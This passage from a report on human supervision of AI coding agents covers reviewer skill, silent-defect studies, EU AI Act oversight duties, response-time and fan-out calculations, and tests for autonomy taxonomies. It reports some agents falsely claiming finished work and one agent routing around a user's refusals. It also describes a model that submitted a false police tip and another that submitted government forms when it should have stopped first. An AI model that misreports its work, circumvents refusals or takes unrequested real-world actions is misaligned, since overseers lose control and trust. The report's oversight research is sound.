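Setting aside time to read a change helps only if the reader can spot errors in it. To catch the delivery dates that the agent stored without a time zone, the online shop's developer needs three kinds of skill. First, they need to know the task, in this case that a date without a time zone can shift by a day for customers far away. Second, they need to know how agents fail. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken, so an agent's report of success is weak evidence. Third, they need to know how to look for evidence, for instance by placing a test order as a customer in Auckland and checking which day appears.

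A person can have one of these skills without the others. For example, a database engineer may never have used an agent, and someone who uses agents daily may not know why time zones matter. A person can have the title "approver" without having any of the three skills.

### How people miss silent defects

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several had not realised that they had stopped checking until something went wrong. One recalled starting to verify things again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

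The researchers then gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a silent defect in two. In the other two, a defect made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. Participants had to get the checks to pass before moving on, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

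Participants readily spotted the visible failures, as expected when a message points them out. They corrected only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point more thorough for the one they caught. A manager might therefore learn more by asking a reviewer "did you check this more or less than usual?" than "are you sure?"

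Dissanayake and colleagues also traced what each participant did, using their messages to the agent, their tests and their edits. The 43 uncorrected defects divide as follows.

| Where the supervision broke down | Defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
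| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent wrote code to total a customer's charges, and the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its work might not expose it, and testing a cancelled charge would not, even though cancellations were also part of the task. To think of the refund test, a person has to know what a refund does to a balance and realise that nobody has tested one.

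In 29 of the 43 cases, participants never examined a risk specific to the task. That looks like a lack of skill in finding evidence, but the experiment cannot distinguish it from a lack of effort. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem worth more work. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the defect.

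Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners corrected 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These figures are rough because participants rated their own skill, and only six were beginners and seven advanced. Experience with AI agents showed no clear relationship with success. A sample of 36 could easily be too small to reveal a modest effect, and frequent use of agents is different from studying how they fail. Still, the result is a reason not to choose supervisors merely because they use agents a lot.

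Results varied even more between tasks than between people. Participants corrected 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in another, although they had the same agent and the same controls in both. Any scale of autonomy would put the two tasks at the same level.

### How working developers get by

Short exercises with planted errors leave out much of what supervisors do at work. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The researchers identified four kinds of supervision: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the work with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result.

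Knowledge of how agents fail is especially useful in the first two. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others broke large jobs into small pieces, because an agent making many decisions alone might contradict an early one hours later. One said it helped to know what an agent usually gets wrong and what it almost always gets right. Much of this work happens before there is anything to approve, so a role defined by approval leaves it out.

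When reviewing results, the developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the changes and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That is reasonable, because a developer who inspected everything would lose much of the benefit of having an agent. But the second shortcut cannot catch a silent defect. The fourth is more worrying, because it leads people to check least in the areas they know least about. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit".

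The interviews show that experienced people use these shortcuts, but not how common the shortcuts are. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some idea. They recruited developers through social media, referrals and a paid research platform in August and September 2026, and kept 203 of 583 responses after strict screening. Half of the remaining respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

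*Let the Agent Do It?* studied how people handle permission prompts by interviewing 18 software practitioners and then surveying 115. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood how their agents behaved, yet 63% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The interviewees may have been more candid because they had to explain what they knew instead of ticking a box. Neither group took a test, so their real understanding could be better or worse than they thought.

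Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. About 77% took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. These habits would probably draw attention to a command that resets a database, but they would do little to catch a mistake in a routine edit.

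Even a correct refusal may not stop an agent from pursuing the same goal another way. One interviewee turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusal. An approver who does not know that agents do this may think that refusing a command also rules out its purpose.

Knowing that agents can be dangerous does not seem to be enough either. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or of a concerning practice, often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The odds were still 2.8 times as high (95% interval 1.3 to 5.8) after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness of incidents is unlikely to make people careless,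 and some other difference between the two groups may explain the gap. But the result gives little support to training based mainly on warnings. Supervisors may need to practise recognising a particular kind of failure before knowing about it helps them.

### What expertise changes

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) has the largest data set on expertise, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. On this scale, a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language is a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice when it breaks one.

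| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate or above |
|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions with the same type of work, estimated value, month and subject, and with users from the same broad occupational group. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, which suggests that a working knowledge of the task is nearly as useful as mastery. A software background mattered less than one might expect. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those run by people in software-related jobs showed firm evidence of success, compared with 29% for everyone else.

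Anthropic's study does not show that a working knowledge is also enough to supervise an agent, because it measured whether people got what they set out to get, not whether they caught the agent's errors. A session could count as a success because the user seemed satisfied and the tests passed. A session in which someone accepted the code that ignored refunds could have met the strictest standard.

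The expertise rating is also partly circular. The model based it on how precisely people gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. Someone who steers an agent well will therefore be rated as an expert, whatever they knew beforehand. The data are good evidence that people who behave like experts finish more work and recover better from visible problems. For silent defects, the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is more relevant, despite its small size. Even the advanced programmers in that experiment left more than four in ten silent defects uncorrected.

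Expertise may also increase the amount of work to supervise. A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. An expert reviewing the result therefore reads a lot of work that follows from the agent's choices.

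### Does using agents wear these skills away?

Some users of AI agents think they are losing skills, as Bainbridge feared plant operators would. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. That suggests many developers see some value in working by hand, but it doesn't suggest that the others have become less able.

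*Let the Agent Do It?* cites a 2026 study by Balepur and colleagues in which students using coding agents did better at completing their initial task but understood the code less well. The study measured understanding, which is stronger evidence than people's impressions of themselves. However, failing to understand a particular program is different from losing a skill. A developer who has not followed the agent's work can still read it, but one who has forgotten how to trace a fault cannot recover so easily. Students may never acquire the skill in the first place.

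To measure skill loss, researchers would need to test how well developers find planted defects without help, have some of them work with agents for several months while the others work without them, and then test everyone again. Without the first test, a difference between the groups might only reflect who likes using agents, and without the comparison group, a lower score might only mean that the second test was harder. Neither the students' results nor the developers' accounts provide these measurements, so they make skill loss plausible but do not show how large it is or how quickly it happens.

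Supervising can also improve a person's skill. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three. They corrected 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they were better at recognising what their checks revealed. The feedback may have taught them this, but they had also had more practice, and one participant said the feedback simply made them suspect a trap. Any extra alertness may fade quickly. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is suggestive at best.

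Supervisors at work may get much less feedback, because nobody tells them which of the changes they approved last month were wrong.

### What EU law requires of the person

The EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee "high-risk" systems to be competent. These systems include some used in education and employment. An agent that ranks job applicants could qualify, though a coding agent at an online shop usually would not.

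The Act divides duties between the provider, who supplies the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable the overseers to do five things. The last column of the table below compares these five abilities with the five user roles of Feng and colleagues.

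| What the overseer must be able to do | What the user's role settles |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | Nothing |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Nothing |
| Interpret its output correctly | Nothing |
| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Which controls the person has, but not when to use them |
| Intervene, or bring it to a safe stop | Whether there is a way to stop it, but not when to do so |

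*Article 26*, also on the European Commission's site, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera against a database, Article 14 also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. This two-person rule has some exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

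Neither article applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. The law firm Garrigues says they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

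The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), weakened a more general duty on organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendment did not change Article 26, so a deployer cannot meet its duty for high-risk systems by offering everyone a course without making sure that the overseer learned enough.

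Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, but it contains no scale of autonomy. A deployer could borrow one, and the user roles would help it check which controls the overseer has, but not choose the overseer. For the hiring agent, neither "necessary competence" nor "approver" specifies whether that person needs to know employment law, the job on offer, the ways such systems misjudge applicants, or all of these, so the deployer would have to decide.

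Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the legal duty to conflict with the shortcuts they observed. An overseer who treats a passing test as proof may be showing the over-reliance that Article 14 warns about, even if they have a stop button and the authority to reject the work.

The driving levels come closer to naming a qualification, because a carmaker can rely on a driving licence as evidence that a person can drive. Supervisors of agents have no single equivalent, because the knowledge they need changes with the task. For each job it gives an agent, a deployer would have to write down what the person checking the work must know and how they have shown they know it.

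## How fast must a supervisor respond, and how many agents can one person watch?

A supervisor may have all the skill a job needs and still act too late. For a software agent,

time margin = T − (n + u + a),

where T is the time until the error becomes irreversible, and n, u and a are the times for noticing, understanding and acting. A driver taking over a car has seconds for all three. A developer may have no time at all if the error is an email to the wrong customer, or weeks if it is a bad setting in a program that the company has not yet released.

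The time a supervisor takes to notice an error depends on whether anyone is looking and whether the error leaves a visible sign. The time to understand it depends on the supervisor's knowledge and on how clear a record the agent keeps. The time to act depends on the controls, and a better stop button shortens only this step. In *Fan-out*, a study of people controlling several simulated robots, Olsen and Wood judged that giving the command took up a minor part of the time people spent on each robot.

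Noticing a problem can take a supervisor longer than solving it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. The drones flew themselves, and the person changed their plans when something unexpected happened. The average delay was 264 seconds for problems the person had not noticed, 82 seconds for working out and sending a solution, and 35 seconds for problems that had to wait their turn. Only three people used each version of the software and the delays varied widely, so the exact ratio means little, but faster controls would not have reduced the largest delay.

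### Gaining time without changing the level

An organisation can also make T longer. Suppose the online shop's coding agent is about to reset the live database. The times below are invented.

| Arrangement | T | Time the supervisor needs | Time margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reset runs after 30 seconds unless someone cancels it | 30 s | 8 min: 5 to see the alert, 2 to understand it, 1 to cancel | −7.5 min |
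| The same, with a delay of an hour | 60 min | 8 min | +52 min |
| The reset runs at once, but a backup lasts 24 hours | 24 h | 1 h: 20 min to notice missing orders, 25 to find the cause, 15 to restore them | +23 h |

The first two arrangements are at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Adding a backup changes neither what the agent may do without asking nor the user's role, so the agent's level stays the same.

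A delay helps only if the developer sees the alert, because nothing has gone wrong yet to attract attention. With a backup, the developer can notice the error from the missing orders, but the shop still loses any orders placed since the last copy. Delays also hold up harmless commands. Olsen and Goodrich describe a similar trade-off in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, where people can leave a slower robot alone for longer, but it takes longer to reach its target.

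A staged release, in which a few customers get a change before everyone else, limits the harm done while a developer finds and repairs a fault, but it doesn't help anyone notice the fault sooner. Suppose the delivery dates that the agent stored without a time zone would cause 2,000 wrong orders a day in a full release, and one affected customer in 50 complains immediately. On average, the shop will hear about the problem after 50 wrong orders, which takes 36 minutes with a full release and two and a half days with a release to 1% of customers. If the developer then needs six hours to find and repair the fault, the full release produces another 500 wrong orders and the staged release produces five.

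### How long agents run and how often people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turn in every thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

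A developer can easily watch a 45-second turn from start to finish, but few people would watch a 45-minute turn as closely. An error in the fifth minute of the longer turn can cause further trouble for 40 minutes before the agent stops. The median is therefore a poor guide to how fast supervisors need to respond on long jobs.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets these changes as a move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

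That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users are unusual and may have worked differently from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval of every action by default at that time.

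The number of interruptions does not show whether they came in time. A developer who stops the agent ten seconds before it resets the database and one who stops it ten seconds after each add one to the count. The count also leaves out turns in which somebody should have interrupted but didn't, and errors that people found after the turn ended.

Many interruptions have little to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they had already received enough help. To find out whether people interrupt in time, researchers would need to record when the agent made each error, when the user stopped it and when the error became irreversible.

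Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses give the supervisor time to think but, like a car's takeover requests, they happen only when the system detects a problem.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Claude classified the actions and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. That is reassuring, though Claude could not see everything the customers' systems did with an action.

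### A false tip that went uncorrected for 81 days

On 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a form, suggesting that it might have information about a case.

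Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune reports that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The 81 days include both discovering the tip and reporting it, so Anthropic may have noticed it some time before October. Correcting the error should have taken only a phone call to the police to withdraw the tip, probably with little harm done if no detective had started work on it. Yet the tip stood for nearly 12 weeks, and the spam label may have done more to protect the investigation in that time than any supervisor did.

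In Feng and colleagues' scheme, anyone supervising a run like this would be an observer, at Level 5, whether they read the submitted forms the next morning or three months later.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) mentions another case, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first. A pause before submission gives the supervisor no extra time if the agent can skip it. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which prevents such errors without requiring a supervisor to notice them faster.

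The Philadelphia case shows that detection can be very slow even when correction is easy. It does not show how long detection usually takes, because errors caught within an hour rarely make the news.

### How many agents fit into one person's time

Fan-out is the number of agents one person can supervise at once without neglecting any. The idea comes from robotics. Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time (IT), which is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. Each cycle lasts NT + IT, and the robot occupies the person for IT of that. The number of robots that fit into one person's time is therefore

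fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

Suppose a coding agent can run unattended for 12 minutes and each check takes 3 minutes. One person can then manage 12/3 + 1 = 5 agents, because after checking the first, they have 12 minutes to check the other four before the first needs attention again.

Cummings and Mitchell argue that this is too optimistic because it leaves out waiting time (WT). An agent may wait because the person is busy or has not noticed that it needs help. They add this time to the interaction time:

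fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If waiting adds one minute to each check, the result is 12/(3 + 1) + 1 = 4 agents. A minute spent remembering what the agent was doing has the same effect, because it makes the interaction longer. In the busier sessions of the drone experiment, including waiting time reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%. The smallest reduction was for the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired weapons unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Even with that version, people sometimes failed to notice that a drone needed attention.

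In the original example, a person who supervises five agents is busy for all 15 minutes of every cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay within 70%, the person could supervise at most 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 agents, or three in practice.

### When the formula fails

The basic formula assumes that the agents are alike, work independently and need attention at regular intervals. It also assumes that the person knows immediately which one needs help. All of these assumptions can fail with real agents.

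Irregular needs create queues. Suppose the five agents still average 12 minutes of running and 3 minutes per check, but both times vary randomly. In a standard queueing model with exponentially distributed times, each agent waits an average of 3.7 minutes for its check, even though the person is idle a fifth of the time. This happens because sometimes three agents need help together and at other times none do.

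Fan-out does not always overestimate how many agents one person can manage, even when agents must queue for help. In simulations of robots surveying an area, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest manageable team was always at least as big as fan-out predicted. The order in which the person helped the robots also greatly affected how much they surveyed. However, a coding agent that keeps working after a mistake may do more damage than a survey robot, which mainly loses time while it waits for help.

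Each agent may also take more of the person's time as the number of agents grows. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to help, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving it a command. With more robots, choosing takes longer, and so does recalling if the robots' situations differ. A developer with ten agents on ten unrelated projects will probably need longer for each check than one with ten agents making the same small repair in different files.

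Neglect time also depends on the person. Olsen and Wood first measured it by letting a robot run alone until it stopped making progress, but this overestimated how long people left robots alone. People redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it shorter tasks because they did not trust it with long ones. The doctoral dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) likewise criticises older models for confusing what a robot can do with how people behave, and for making overly optimistic predictions.

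Agents that work on the same code are not independent. If one changes how the shop stores dates while another writes the delivery emails, the developer has to check that each change works and that the two work together.

A larger difference is that the simplest robots in this research stopped when they hit an obstacle, so the person could see that they needed help. An agent that has introduced a silent defect keeps working. Its neglect time, properly measured, ended when it made the error, but the supervisor gets no sign of this.

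The number of agents a person can safely supervise therefore also depends on how soon an error becomes irreversible. Suppose the developer checks N agents in turn, each check takes c minutes, and an agent makes an error immediately after its check. The developer will finish the next check on that agent N × c minutes later. To correct the error in time, they need

N × c ≤ T, or N ≤ T / c.

With five agents and 3-minute checks, the developer may take 15 minutes to correct the error. If the error becomes irreversible after 10 minutes, the time margin is −5 minutes, and the developer can safely supervise only three agents. A backup that lasts a day removes this limit, but fan-out still limits how many agents the developer can keep working properly. Both calculations assume that every check catches the error, but the planted-command and silent-defect experiments suggest that many checks would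 miss it.

### Most taxonomies rate one agent at a time

Feng and colleagues' user roles, the driving levels and the TrustX risk tiers each apply to one system at a time. Neither they nor the action-level schemes record how many other agents the same person supervises.

Suppose a Level 4 agent asks its approver a question every 20 minutes. A person who supervises ten such agents will receive a question every two minutes on average. That person is still an approver of Level 4 agents, but has far less time to consider each answer.

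Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that supervising many agents becomes a problem of allocating attention. One person may be able to supervise a single agent in detail but not hundreds, so an organisation needs rules for deciding which agents deserve scrutiny and when an agent must stop and ask. Foster also points out that failures can result from several agents' actions, and that even advanced models cannot reliably identify which agent made the decisive mistake. A supervisor of many agents may therefore take longer both to notice an error and to understand it.

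Osmani proposes rating the number of agents separately. His guide has one axis for "agency", meaning how far a single agent can go without its user, and another for "orchestration", meaning how many agents run and who coordinates them:

| | Agency | Orchestration |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The agent suggests actions and waits for a decision | One agent works on one thing |
| Middle | The agent does a defined task and reports its progress with evidence | Several agents work separately, each with its own copy of the code |
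| High | The agent pursues a goal, trying different approaches | A coordinating system hands out work continuously, and a person steps in when something fails |

The two can vary independently. One developer might let a single agent work on a difficult goal all night, then have one long record to understand in the morning. Another might run 20 agents that each suggest a one-line change and wait, which leaves many small decisions to make. A single ladder doesn't distinguish these jobs well. Osmani keeps a six-level ladder alongside his axes, with parallel work at Level 4 and coordination by a managing agent at Level 5, so anyone who uses only the ladder loses the distinction the axes were meant to add.

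He recommends increasing one axis at a time and warns that, after the first few agents, each additional one requires more effort from its user. He also advises against running dozens of agents while a person still coordinates every dependency by hand. He expects long review queues and too many alerts at the top of the orchestration axis. The most automated version of the drone experiment, where people could veto the software's actions, gives some reason to take the warning seriously, though it involved four drones and only three people.

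The orchestration axis is an improvement, but it does not measure supervisory demand. Ten agents that only read files may need less attention than two that can change a live database. The number of agents also becomes ambiguous when one agent manages the others, because the person deals with one agent but may be responsible for the work of a hundred.

Osmani advises teams to track the average time between interventions and the review time for each accepted change. These are close to neglect time and interaction time, so a team could use them to roughly estimate its own fan-out. But the time between interventions would be misleading if people had stopped checking their agents, because the team would then appear able to supervise an unlimited number of them.

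## How can one test whether a taxonomy is useful for oversight?

An organisation that sets supervision by autonomy level assumes that agents at the same level need similar attention, skill and speed from their supervisors. The eight tests below combine existing human-factors measures that could check this assumption. The combination is a proposal that nobody has validated.

| Test | Procedure | Statistic | What counts as failure |
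|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreement | Two people rate the same agents separately, from the same documents | Cohen's kappa | Below 0.6, or frequent disagreement over whether a person must approve actions |
| 2. Separation | Measure the attention each agent needs, then group the agents by level | Share of variance explained | No more than a random grouping would explain |
| 3. Order | Rank the agents by attention, skill and response time separately | Kendall's tau for each demand | The order breaks for one demand and the taxonomy doesn't say so |
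| 4. Catching errors | Plant errors after many routine cases | Catch rate, sensitivity and criterion | Catch rate below the target |
| 5. Time | Time supervisors from the start of an error to its correction | Share of cases with a positive time margin | Share below the target |
| 6. Skill | Give the same planted errors to people with different qualifications | Lowest qualification that reaches the target catch rate | No group reaches the target, or agents at one level need very different qualifications |
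| 7. Added value | Predict demand from reversibility, ease of checking and capability, then add the level | Improvement in prediction | No improvement |
| 8. Staffing | Staff new agents by level and count the harmful errors that get through | Missed errors per 1,000 actions | Target missed, or no better than sharing the same hours equally |

The thresholds are suggestions. An organisation should set its own before it sees any results, or it may choose thresholds that its taxonomy happens to pass. Tests 4 to 6 give a result for each agent, so a taxonomy also fails them if agents at the same level get widely different results.

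Tests 2, 3 and 7 depend on how researchers measure the attention an agent needs. The minutes people must spend to reach a fixed catch rate, such as 80%, are a better measure than the minutes they do spend, since a supervisor may give one minute an hour to an agent that needs 20. For some agents no amount of time may be enough, and then the organisation should not rely on a person as the safeguard.

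### What researchers have tried so far

No published study appears to have run most of these tests on a taxonomy of AI agents. Lassiter and Bent observe that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which usually involve no supervisor.

The closest proposal comes from banking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), sets out five tiers, from T0 for tools that only read or suggest to T4 for agents that act without approval. At T2 a person approves every material action, while at T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure.

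To check that an agent belongs at T2, Hsu and colleagues would record how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject the agent's proposals. They would also run habituation tests, in which reviewers receive wrong proposals that the system blocks before they take effect. At T3, they would time how long a person takes to acknowledge a request for help and to gain competent control. These measures are close to tests 4 and 5, but the draft reports no results from them. It lists as open questions how consistently reviewers would agree on an agent's tier and whether complacency tests predict behavior in real operations.

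Hsu and colleagues also argue that an agent whose actions people approve by reflex has a higher tier in practice than its settings suggest. That description is fair, but it makes the tier depend partly on how well people supervise. A bank could not then use the tier to predict the quality of supervision, because it would have to measure that quality to find the tier.

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) turned three levels from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale into experimental conditions. In one condition, people approved every message an agent wrote, in another they approved only messages that might contain sensitive information, and in the third they could only watch. The study measured privacy concerns and trust, so it doesn't show whether the levels predict a supervisor's work.

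### Do people agree on an agent's level?

If two employees put the same agent at different levels, its supervision will depend on who did the paperwork. Simple agreement can mislead, because raters who put nearly everything at Level 3 will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance.

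Results on similar scales vary widely. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used an agent for a data-science task, and raters placed each person's delegation on a five-level scale. The raters chose the same level half the time and never differed by more than one level. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.65. If all five levels had been equally common, the same 50% agreement would give an ordinary kappa of only (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.38.

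Partial credit is risky here, though reasonable for many purposes, because two raters who are one level apart may disagree about whether the agent waits for approval, which is what a supervisor most needs to know. Anyone running test 1 should therefore report agreement on that question separately.

In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), AI experts rated work tasks by how much human involvement they would need. Their agreement was 0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles any number of raters. That figure followed additional reviews to keep the ratings of each task close together, so agreement without them may have been lower.

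Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, did much better, with a kappa of 0.94. They used a fixed list of rules to sort developers' written answers about how much autonomy the developers would accept. For instance, an answer that required approval before the AI acted went to the third of five levels, and one that let the AI act unless a person objected went to the fourth. Explicit rules probably help, but sorting a sentence by its wording is easier than working out from a manual when an agent will stop and ask.

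None of these three studies rated agents, unlike the scoring of AutoGen applications from their code, where agreement was 0.64 overall.

*The Delegation Divide* (2026), which rates how far agents could take over tasks in different occupations, followed good practice by setting a minimum alpha of 0.60 in advance and committing to report the result whatever it was. But nobody recorded which person had rated which task, so it cannot calculate how well the human raters agreed.

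### Does the level track the supervisor's work?

Suppose a company measures how many minutes of attention per hour six agents need. The figures are invented.

| Agent | Level | Minutes per hour | Can people undo its actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 3 | 14 | No |
| C | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| D | 4 | 40 | No |
| E | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| F | 5 | 3 | Yes |

The overall average is 12 minutes. To find the total variation, take each agent's distance from 12, square it and add the results, which gives 1,058. The averages for Levels 3, 4 and 5 are 12, 22 and 2 minutes. Replacing each agent's figure with its level's average leaves a variation of

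2 × (12 − 12)² + 2 × (22 − 12)² + 2 × (2 − 12)² = 400.

Level therefore explains about 38% of the variance (400 / 1,058). Most of the rest comes from Level 4, where one agent needs 4 minutes and another needs 40.

Now group the same agents by whether people can undo their actions. The four reversible agents average 4.5 minutes and the other two average 27, so the explained variation is

4 × (4.5 − 12)² + 2 × (27 − 12)² = 675,

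or 64% of the total. A manager who knew only whether each agent's actions were reversible would predict its needs better than one who knew only its level.

The 38% explained by the three levels is no better than random grouping would achieve on average. Any grouping explains some variance by luck, and with k groups and N agents the average from random grouping is (k − 1) / (N − 1). For three levels and six agents that is 2/5, or 40%. Two random groups of these sizes would explain 20% on average, so 64% looks better. But there are only 15 ways to pick two agents out of six, so even the best possible split has a 1 in 15 chance of turning up at random, and a real test needs far more agents.

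Test 3 gives a more favourable result on the same data. In 10 of the 12 pairs of agents at different levels, the agent at the higher level needs less attention. Both exceptions involve agent D, which needs more attention than all the others combined. A taxonomy can therefore get the order mostly right and still mislead a manager about the agent that needs the most attention.

The order of the levels must also hold for each demand separately. At Level 3 of SAE International's driving standard, the person can pay less attention but must still be able to drive. The standard passes on this point because it states both requirements. If a taxonomy makes no predictions about skill or response time, nobody can test it on them or use it to plan for them.

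Test 7 is whether an agent's autonomy level is worth recording once an organisation knows three simpler things about the agent: whether people can undo its actions, whether they can easily check its work, and how often it makes mistakes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises organisations to match intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action, and to relax approval requirements based on evidence of an agent's performance instead of fixing its autonomy level permanently.

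With six agents, we can try only reversibility. Adding the level raises the explained variance from 64% to 76%. But extra categories always raise this figure, and after the standard adjustment for the number of categories, it falls from 55% to 39%, so the level fails the test on these invented data. With real data, it would be better to fit the prediction on some agents and check it on others.

Some taxonomies cannot pass test 7 because of how they define their levels. For example, the level that Wang and colleagues propose is itself a measure of capability, so it can add little to another such measure. Levels based on the user's role are more likely to pass because they record when the agent stops to ask.

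### Do supervisors catch planted errors?

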